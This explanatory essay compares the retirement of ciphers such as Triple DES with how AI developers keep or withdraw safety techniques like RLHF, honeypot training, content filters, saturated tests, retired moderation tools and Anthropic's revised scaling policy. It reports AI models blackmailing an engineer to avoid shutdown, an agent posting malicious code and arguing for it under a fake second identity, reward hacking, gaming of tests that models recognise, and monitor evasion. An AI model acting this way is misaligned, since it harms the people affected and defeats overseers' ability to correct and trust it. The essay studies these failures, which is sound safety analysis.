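In 2018, PCI SSC made it easier to check for fixed keys. It required companies to list their keys, with the cipher and length of each, and required those that process PINs to diagram which keys protect each stage of a payment. Assessors can look for fixed keys in these records more easily than they can enforce NIST's data limit. But the rule against fixed keys only limits how much data each key encrypts. Because the cipher's 112-bit strength cannot increase, the exception for Triple DES also needs an end date, which the international PIN rules lack.

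## AI safety techniques that remain in use after published failures

Payment companies can justify keeping Triple DES in terminals that change keys for every payment, because they know when its small blocks are safe. AI developers also keep using safety techniques after researchers publish failures in them, and whether that is reasonable depends on the kind of failure.

Single DES failed outright. Once EFF had built its machine, someone with a few hundred thousand dollars could break the encryption however carefully it had been used. Triple DES worked as long as users limited how much data they encrypted under one key, and Sweet32 endangered those who exceeded that limit. A technique that has failed outright must be withdrawn, but one that works within limits can stay in use if its users know the limits and have an alternative for cases outside them. Most published failures of AI safety techniques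 resemble that of Triple DES. However, the limit for a 64-bit block can be calculated, while AI developers usually learn where a technique stops working when a model misbehaves.

### Training on ratings and scores

Developers first train a language model to continue text from an enormous collection of human writing, and at that stage it will imitate dangerous text as readily as helpful text. They then train it to act as an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second program, the preference model, to predict which answers people will like. The preference model then scores new answers in bulk, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is useful because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to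 define one. Where a computer can check the result, such as by running a set of tests on a program, developers can use the result as the score.

Training a model on a score strengthens whatever behavior earns it, including behavior the developer never wanted. Developers have known this for at least ten years. OpenAI's December 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, so the program steered in circles, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

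Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward for doing something its designers did not intend. The AI safety researcher Alex Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward seeking, in which the model works out what will score well and acts on that. The boat program hacked its reward without seeking it, since it had no concept of a reward. A more capable model may seek reward without hacking it. For example, it may notice that it could fake a pass on a programming test, but do the work properly because the grader would probably catch the fake. Such a model behaves faultlessly only as long as it expects someone to check.

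The most prominent recent warning about this kind of training came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF while leading alignment research at OpenAI and was later head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto, and said that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, described RLHF as a temporary "band-aid". In their view, it gives a model an incentive to get a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading.

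Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His risk figures are judgements rather than measurements. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as putting the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These figures cover everything that could go wrong with very capable AI, and the weakness of RLHF is only one part of his reasoning.

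Christiano's example was a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude. According to Field, it posted malicious code in a public software project to complete its assigned challenge. When the project's human maintainer stood in the way, it created a second identity, which posed as a user of the product and argued for accepting the code. The episode shows that Claude's training had not prevented such conduct, but not that the pursuit of high scores caused it, because the same thing could happen if the training had never covered this sort of situation.

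Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the case for blaming the incentives. In the training that Baum analyses, an agent earns a reward for completing its task and pays a penalty if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The monitor misses some violations. Suppose that breaking the rule adds G to the reward the agent can expect from the task, that the monitor catches a fraction d of violations, and that the penalty is P. Breaking the rule then pays whenever

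G > d × P

As an invented example, suppose a forbidden shortcut raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% on a task worth one point, so G is 0.3. With a penalty of two points, obeying the rule scores better on average only if the monitor catches more than 15% of violations. If it catches fewer, training favours breaking the rule.

Baum accepts that a better monitor helps, but further training can also make the agent better at evading it, so more training may make the agent less safe. Separate training on safety rules may not be enough either, because a model that can tell such training apart from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during that training. That would explain how a model can discuss a rule sensibly and then break it while working. Baum's analysis shows what training could favour, but not how often training has this effect.

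The most detailed measurements point to a different cause, at least for one failure. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from many developers sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to prevent their shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The report concluded that the main cause was that safety training had not covered situations like these, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved machines. It also considered whether safety training, or training for other abilities, had accidentally rewarded such conduct, but did not find either to be the main cause.

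Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models was RLHF on conversations that did not involve software tools. This was enough for models that people mainly chatted with, but not for agents. When the researchers repeated a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell slightly and then levelled off. It should have risen if the training had been teaching misconduct. Behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster when the researchers added descriptions of software tools to some of the conversations, even though the model never needed the tools.

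The preference model had the same weakness. When Kutasov and colleagues tried using it to pick good answers for new training data, it did worse than a general-purpose language model acting as judge. They believe it was poorly calibrated on how an AI should behave in such a dilemma. RLHF had worked for conversations, but Anthropic had also relied on it for agents, where it worked less well.

This finding does not answer Christiano's objection, because gaps in coverage and bad incentives are separate problems, and a model can have both. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their remedies to stop a model from learning reward hacking in training tasks that encourage it.

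There is also evidence that training on scores can improve a model's general conduct. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report that OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and saw improvements across several safety benchmarks. OpenAI's training data is not public, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own and tried to reproduce the result on open models. They succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B with only 100 training steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. The model did better in subject areas that the training had left out, and it became harder to push into a harmful persona. The gains on two other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

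Everyday experience also counts in the method's favour. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current models "pretty well aligned" and said he was worried about future ones. He wrote this in November 2025, before the incident Christiano described.

Developers keep training on ratings and scores mainly because no other method does everything this training does. Kutasov and colleagues say their own methods supplement good reinforcement learning but cannot replace it. Christiano holds a similar view. In Patel's summary, he thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He mainly objects to relying on the method once models are far more capable than the people who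 grade them. Hinton compared that situation to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

When a safety test exposes bad behaviour, the obvious repair is to train the model on similar cases until it passes. Anthropic tried this. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write tens of thousands of honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation.

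Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test runs before this training and 15% afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. This is a small improvement, given that every training example showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test.

The researchers then improved the answers without changing the scenarios. They gave the model extra instructions while it generated the new answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often, while the earlier ones had tended simply to ignore the temptation. Misbehaviour fell to 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

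Another set of training data looked much less like the test. It consists of ordinary conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For example, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave and why. The table measures the data in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, which are usually somewhat shorter than a word.

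| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like cases, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like cases, right action with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the best test-like data with 1/28 as much text. Most of its effect came from the rewriting step. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

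The last two models in the table look equally safe on the test, but they differed in an automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, while training on test-like cases brought no improvement. The researchers therefore consider test-like training risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

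Anthropic's released models are consistent with this, although they differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on any of the test-like cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its test scores may also be misleadingly good. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that it got a perfect score on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Christiano about AI systems in general.

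*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a theoretical model of when training carries over to situations it did not cover. The model applies to new employees and children as well as to AI. A trainer picks some situations and prescribes what the agent should do in them. The agent follows its training in those situations and acts on its own preferences everywhere else. Its preferences differ from the trainer's by some bias, which training can shift. The agent settles on the new bias that minimises a weighted average of its losses under its old preferences and its losses under its new ones.

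How much training helps in untrained situations depends on which biases the agent can have. If the possible biases are limited, correcting the agent in some situations also changes it in others, so the trainer should over-correct and choose situations partly for their effect on the rest. If the bias can take any form, the agent can adapt to each trained situation separately and stay the same elsewhere, so the trainer can only correct the agent in the most valuable situations. The honeypot result looks much like this second possibility. Gao and Wolitzky find that under more pessimistic assumptions, it may be best not to train at all.

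Kutasov and colleagues had better results when they taught principles, by training models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation, and none was written to target blackmail. Training on both cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not fully understand why it works. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests they had not completely taken on Claude's character.

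Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, has recently investigated real incidents in which Claude attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from "Teaching Claude Why" on every model since Opus 4.5, so the models in the 2026 incidents had presumably received the better training. The two accounts are compatible, because training on principles can generalise further than training on test-like cases without generalising far enough to prevent such incidents.

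There is also evidence that training against measured failures can bring improvements beyond the benchmarks used in training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception and flattery. The agents worked on one failure at a time but had to improve several benchmarks at once. Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark they had not trained for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

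Using several benchmarks may have made it harder for a method to succeed by fitting the details of one, although Chen and colleagues' results do not establish this. Anthropic points out in its summary of the work that audits are only proxies for real-world misconduct, and that nobody tested whether the improvement survives long training on other tasks. This is a serious gap because developers usually train their models further on other tasks.

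Kutasov and colleagues still defend direct training for narrow faults, such as a model's weakness to one particular trick. This is sensible because a test for such a fault can cover nearly the whole problem. The blackmail test covered only part of a much broader problem, so a model can learn to pass it while the broader problem remains. Direct training is also attractive because developers can see from a failed test exactly what to train on, and the score then improves. For the broader problem, Anthropic keeps some tests unlike anything in the training data and judges each new method by them.

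### Filters around a model

A filter blocks forbidden requests and answers without changing the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* reports an argument by Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers that any filter using less computing power than the model it protects can be bypassed.

Companies keep using filters for practical reasons. According to Quanta Magazine, developers have few other ways to stop a model from giving dangerous answers. They can retrain it on data without any dangerous ideas, which is hardly feasible when the original data came from nearly the whole internet. They can also adjust the finished model, but this is delicate and easy to get wrong. A filter is much cheaper and easier to deploy, especially when someone finds a weakness after the model is already in public use. This explanation comes from the magazine, not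 the companies, but filters have a clear advantage in speed, because a company that relied on retraining alone would leave its users exposed to a known weakness until the new model was ready.

A filter has to check traffic quickly and with little compute, so developers make it smaller than the model. The cryptographers' argument applies to filters because of this difference in size. Developers therefore cannot expect to remove the gaps by patching them one at a time, although each patch may still be worthwhile.

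We can know that a filter must have a gap without knowing how hard the gap is to find or how many people will look for it. Every cipher with a finite key also has a gap in this sense, because an attacker can try all the keys. People trust AES because they can estimate how long that would take, but nobody has a comparable estimate for finding the gap in a filter.

How much a gap matters depends on what the filter is there to stop. Suppose that a filter blocks 99 out of 100 forbidden requests and that each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who tries 100 times then has a chance of

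1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

of getting at least one through. If the filter is there to keep insults out of a customer service chat, one miss in a hundred hardly matters. If it is there to withhold instructions for a weapon, a single miss may be enough. Baum makes a similar point about the monitors that watch agents during training: if AI systems can cause major harm, developers may not be able to afford even one failure. The same filter can therefore be a good reason to release one model and a poor reason to release another that knows more dangerous things.

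Filters also check only for the problems their developers anticipated. A filter for weapons instructions isn't designed to catch a blackmail message in one of Anthropic's dilemmas. For that kind of misconduct, developers use monitors that check an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. Lindsey warns that these monitors may be losing coverage. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So a monitor that worked well on one model can miss more on the next, even if nobody has changed it or found a new way around it.

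## How AI developers withdraw or replace safety techniques

Safety tests can also lose their value as models change. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, with a report on its safety testing. The report, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), states that OpenAI's standard tests for forbidden content had become "relatively saturated" and that the company had introduced harder ones.

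### Tests that nearly every model passes

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it, so it no longer shows which model is safer. Suppose one model fails four of a test's 1,000 requests and another fails two. The second model may be twice as safe, but a difference of two answers could easily be chance. If the same models fail 200 and 100 requests on a harder test, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

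OpenAI built its harder tests from real conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, because failures are rare in a random sample of ordinary conversations. To estimate how rare, it took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final answer to each. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100. Failure rates on the harder tests are high by design and do not describe everyday use. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also added simulated users who react to the model's answers, since some failures appear only late in a long conversation.

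OpenAI also replaced its test for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The old test was based on StrongReject, a public benchmark. In the new one, a simulated attacker adapts over several turns. OpenAI ran the older GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new test too, which lets readers tell whether a lower score is due to a worse model or a harder test. It found a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

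A saturated test still has some use, because a new model that suddenly failed it would clearly be worse. But passing it is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the model trained on similar cases. OpenAI kept its two tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. It warned beside the results that both tests came from the same data as the model's training, so they do not show how the model would handle new attacks.

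OpenAI suspended two other tests because it no longer trusted their grading. The tests measure whether a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's written reasoning, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did substantially worse on them than GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's staff read examples and concluded that the grading probably caused much of the decline. In one test, the model's reasoning often mentioned a hint from the testers, and the monitor flagged this. The grader counted the flag as a false alarm because the hint had not visibly changed the final answer. OpenAI said it would leave both tests out of future system cards until it had repaired them.

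The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI admitted that it could not fully rule out a real problem. But OpenAI suspended the measurements on which its new model looked worst, and until the repaired versions appear, outsiders cannot see whether later models have declined further. It could have avoided this by continuing to publish the old scores with a warning, as it did for prompt injection.

### Tools that OpenAI switched off

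A developer can change its own tests from one system card to the next, but it has to be more careful about changing a tool that other people have built into their products or procedures.

In 2023, OpenAI withdrew without notice a classifier that estimated whether a person or an AI system had written a text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced it on 31 January, and the company later added a note that it had been unavailable since 20 July because of its low accuracy. OpenAI knew of this problem at launch, when it reported that, on a difficult set of English texts, the classifier recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Suppose that students wrote 800 of 1,000 essays themselves and used AI for the other 200. At those rates, the classifier would flag 52 of the AI-written essays and 72 of the student-written ones,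 so most of the students it flagged would be innocent.

OpenAI had released the classifier partly to find out whether an imperfect tool was useful, and had warned people not to base decisions mainly on it. Immediate withdrawal was reasonable because continued use could lead to false accusations and teachers could manage without it. OpenAI offered no replacement, only further research into how to trace a text's origin. Many universities were already using other companies' detectors. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that Turnitin's detector had checked 65 million essays in three months.

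OpenAI gave outside developers much more time when it retired its older moderation models, which they used to check text for hate, violence and similar content. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified them on 28 April 2025 and shut the models down on 27 October. The replacement had been available since September 2024. OpenAI reported in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that the new model scored 42% higher in a test of 40 languages and did better in nearly all of them. It could also check images and, like the old models, was free.

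Both the old and new models were available for 13 months, so developers could compare them on their own traffic. This was useful because OpenAI had also changed the scores, which were now intended to reflect the probability that a text broke a rule. A developer who blocked everything above a certain score might therefore have needed a new cut-off. OpenAI gave no specific reason for retiring the old models, only its general practice of retiring models as it launches safer and more capable ones. Anyone still using the old models in late October had to switch or go without a filter.

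By November 2026 OpenAI was giving each model one of three statuses. An active model has no announced shutdown date, a deprecated one has a shutdown date but still works, and a shut-down one no longer accepts ordinary requests. Generally available models get at least six months' notice of shutdown, specialised variants get at least three, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods if safety or legal compliance requires it. These statuses indicate how long a product will be available, whereas NIST's cipher statuses indicate whether users should still rely on a method. A moderation model with a published weakness could therefore remain active as long as OpenAI had no plan to retire it.

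OpenAI also announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close its Evals platform, which developers used to test how well models worked in their applications. Existing tests would become read-only on 31 October, and the platform would close on 30 November. OpenAI recommended Promptfoo, another testing tool, and published a guide to switching to it.

### The end of Perspective

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw is closing Perspective API, a free service that AI developers used both to prepare training data and to test finished models. It gives a short text a score from 0 to 1 for "toxicity". Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. News publishers used the scores to moderate readers' comments, and at its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026)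 identifies 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers used it to filter language models' training data in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61.

The weaknesses of Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring tool had been public for years. In 2018 Jigsaw itself reported that the tool scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Other researchers found that it flagged African-American English too often, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers to cite. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49% and the ranking of 37 language models changed. A model could therefore appear safer because Jigsaw had changed the tool.

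Using Perspective for both filtering and grading hid some of Perspective's errors. If it wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, a developer who filters with it removes that dialect from the training data. The resulting model understands speakers of the dialect less well, but the test appears successful because the model rarely writes in the dialect and Perspective therefore rates its output as less toxic.

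Hartmann and colleagues attribute the tool's continued use to its price, convenience and connection with Google, and to the fact that everyone else used it. Researchers who switched to another tool could no longer compare their results with earlier ones. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the volume of criticism does not show that it was worse than its closed competitors.

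Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and a wish to work on new challenges as the reasons for closing the service, rather than any of these faults. The service ends on 31 December 2026, and the announcement was public by 12 January that year, so existing users had at least 11 months' notice. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher usage limits after February, and it offers no direct help with migration.

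Some users are moving to general-purpose language models. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a user of the forum software Discourse asked whether these were the right replacement, and Falco (2026) replied that they were. Researchers have a harder problem, because after the shutdown nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check an old score or rate a new text in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues therefore saved the scores of 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, for use only in comparisons with past results. They also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave the people who labelled its training data.

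Researchers found no adequate successor to Perspective, Jigsaw's service for scoring toxic comments. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its developers warn that it is biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service would again make researchers dependent on one company, which can change the model without renaming the service. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two filters that anyone can download, let developers define harmful content in a prompt, but the results then depend on that prompt, and people may not record which version they used. Users who replace Perspective may therefore keep some of its problems, much as web servers that gave up RC4 fell back on Triple DES.

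| Tool | Notice given | End of service | Notice period | Stated reason | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text classifier | None | 20 July 2023 | None | Low accuracy | None |
| Older moderation models | 28 April 2025 | 27 October 2025 | About 6 months | Newer models available | New moderation model, from September 2024 |
| Evals platform | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | About 6 months | None given | Promptfoo |
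| Perspective API | By 12 January 2026 | 31 December 2026 | At least 11 months | Lower demand, new priorities | None |

Four cases are too few to establish a general practice. Poor performance was the stated reason for withdrawing only one of the four tools, and its owner removed it without notice. The owners of the other three gave users about six months' notice or more, and none said that the withdrawal date depended on how serious the tool's flaws were.

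### A commitment that Anthropic removed

When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped a promise about what it would do if its safeguards were inadequate. It did not claim that any particular safeguard had failed. The policy describes how Anthropic manages the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to pause if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not yet ready.

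Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on its release, 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the new version no longer implies a pause. Some of the stronger safeguards, such as security against theft by foreign states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

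Anthropic's main reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy was competition. It argued that a company that stopped while others carried on would fall behind, leaving less careful developers in the lead and losing its own ability to do safety research. It also thought the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the change, added that governments had moved slowly on AI safety.

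The announcement also says that Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The biology tests are another case of saturation, with worse consequences because the old policy relied on tests to show when stronger safeguards were necessary.

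The same difficulty arose with the threshold for AI research. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then dropped this threshold, along with the duty to publish a case that the resulting risks were under control, and kept only a higher threshold. This supports critics who think the company moved a limit as its models approached it, though Anthropic could also no longer measure well whether a model had reached that limit.

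To replace the old commitment, Anthropic promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and the internal models it considers significantly more dangerous. Anthropic also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, although people could easily think it had bound itself. Earlier versions contained an escape clause. Under the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that if Anthropic could not make the commitment,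 other companies had little reason to make it.

Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more favourable. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding new reports. But they would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

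The harshest assessment came in July from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change, but also gives it the highest overall grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

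The critics have the stronger argument about what the public lost. People can learn from a risk report that a model is dangerous, but a pause would keep the model from being trained or released. The reports would be useful alongside the old commitment but cannot replace it. Anthropic's best reply is that the commitment was never as firm as it sounded. In April it added a statement to the policy that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, which leaves the decision entirely to the company. It had revised the policy four times since February by July 8, when version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect.

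### Who can require a withdrawal

The owners of these tools and policies made all these decisions themselves. Their safety frameworks contain some rules for safeguards that stop working, but the usual response is to repair them. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for the filters it was developing to prevent misuse for making weapons. If someone found a new jailbreak, the company would patch and retrain the filters and test them against it. If it could not do so immediately, it would strengthen the model's instructions in the meantime.

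Version 3.0 of the policy commits Anthropic to keep at least its existing level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The company can still replace an individual filter without changing the policy. This is sensible, because a rule that named a particular filter could keep it in use after a better one existed. But outsiders then depend on Anthropic's judgement of whether the new filter protects as well as the old one.

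Few people inside the companies can overrule that kind of judgement. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The reviewers may find a weak safeguard, but they cannot order Anthropic to withdraw it. The Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

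Governments have more power, but they use it to regulate models rather than safety techniques. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. A serious incident or a discovery that undermines the tests can be such a reason. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must act, for example by adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model. The Act also lets the European Commission require such steps. A published failure of a safeguard can therefore trigger a review, but only of the models whose safety depends on it. Another company using the same technique would have to decide whether its own case still held.

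The US government can act much faster. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic publicly releasing its model Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. The order took the model away from users but did not set a general rule about the safeguards Anthropic had built around it.

NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and the mitigations for them. It describes the limits of many mitigations, which helps developers choose among them. However, it is voluntary guidance, and it does not classify mitigations as acceptable, deprecated or disallowed, or set dates for ending their use.

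No organisation appears to publish such a status list for AI safety techniques. A developer that wants to know whether others still consider a filter or test reliable has to follow the research and read other companies' system cards. Parts of such a list already exist for tests. The maintainers of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, give each test a version number and record every change that would affect its results. MLCommons, a nonprofit whose safety group includes companies and academics, maintains public safety benchmarks. In 2022 it also took over Dynabench, a testing platform started by Meta.

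Hartmann and colleagues want three academic associations to set up a permanent working group that would archive benchmarks and oversee changes to the models used for measurement. The group could also take over tools that their owners no longer want to run, as MLCommons did with Dynabench. They argue that the main obstacle is that researchers place little value on building and maintaining such tools. Funding is also a problem, because research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance. Privacy is another, because judging a comment in context requires more personal data about the people who write and receive it.

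## Where the comparison with ciphers holds and where it fails

Nobody appears to have published an argument that uses the retirement of a cipher as a precedent for withdrawing AI safety techniques, so the comparison has to rest on the record in each field. The nearest remark is in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), where the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that safety work cannot wait for a later breakthrough, partly because good practice spreads slowly. His example is MD5, a hash function like SHA-1. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, but many systems still used it as late as 2020.

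*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) draws six lessons for AI from the wider history of computer security, but none is about how to retire a method.

The comparison with ciphers holds best for the long delay between the publication of a flaw and the withdrawal of the flawed method. But NIST's way of ending that delay depended on conditions that AI developers mostly lack, starting with an agreed numerical measure of a method's strength.

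### Measuring how strong a safeguard is

Machine-learning researchers have spent more than a decade trying to make systems withstand deliberate attack. Much of that work went into the small problem of image classifiers that can be fooled by changes to a photograph that people can't see, so that a cat is labelled as guacamole, for example. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini told alignment researchers that his field had written over 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years and had made very limited progress. On a standard set of small images, accuracy under attack had risen steadily until about 2020 and then levelled off.

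The robustness of image defences was unusually easy to measure. Researchers agreed on how much of the picture an attacker could change, and they had a standard automatic method to search for the worst change. Even so, they often misjudged their own defences. One defence from a leading security conference classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, and its authors' own test had found no weakness. Carlini changed one character in that test, and accuracy fell to 5%. He said he could check a new image defence in two days, but that he didn't think anyone knew how to check one for a language model.

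Carlini (2019) had earlier compared the two fields in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, crediting the comparison to David Evans. An attacker's chance of success against a good cipher is about 2^−128, and cryptographers call the cipher broken if someone raises this to 2^−127. Against a machine-learning defence, the attacker's chance starts at 2^−1, or one in two, and people call the defence broken when every attempt succeeds.

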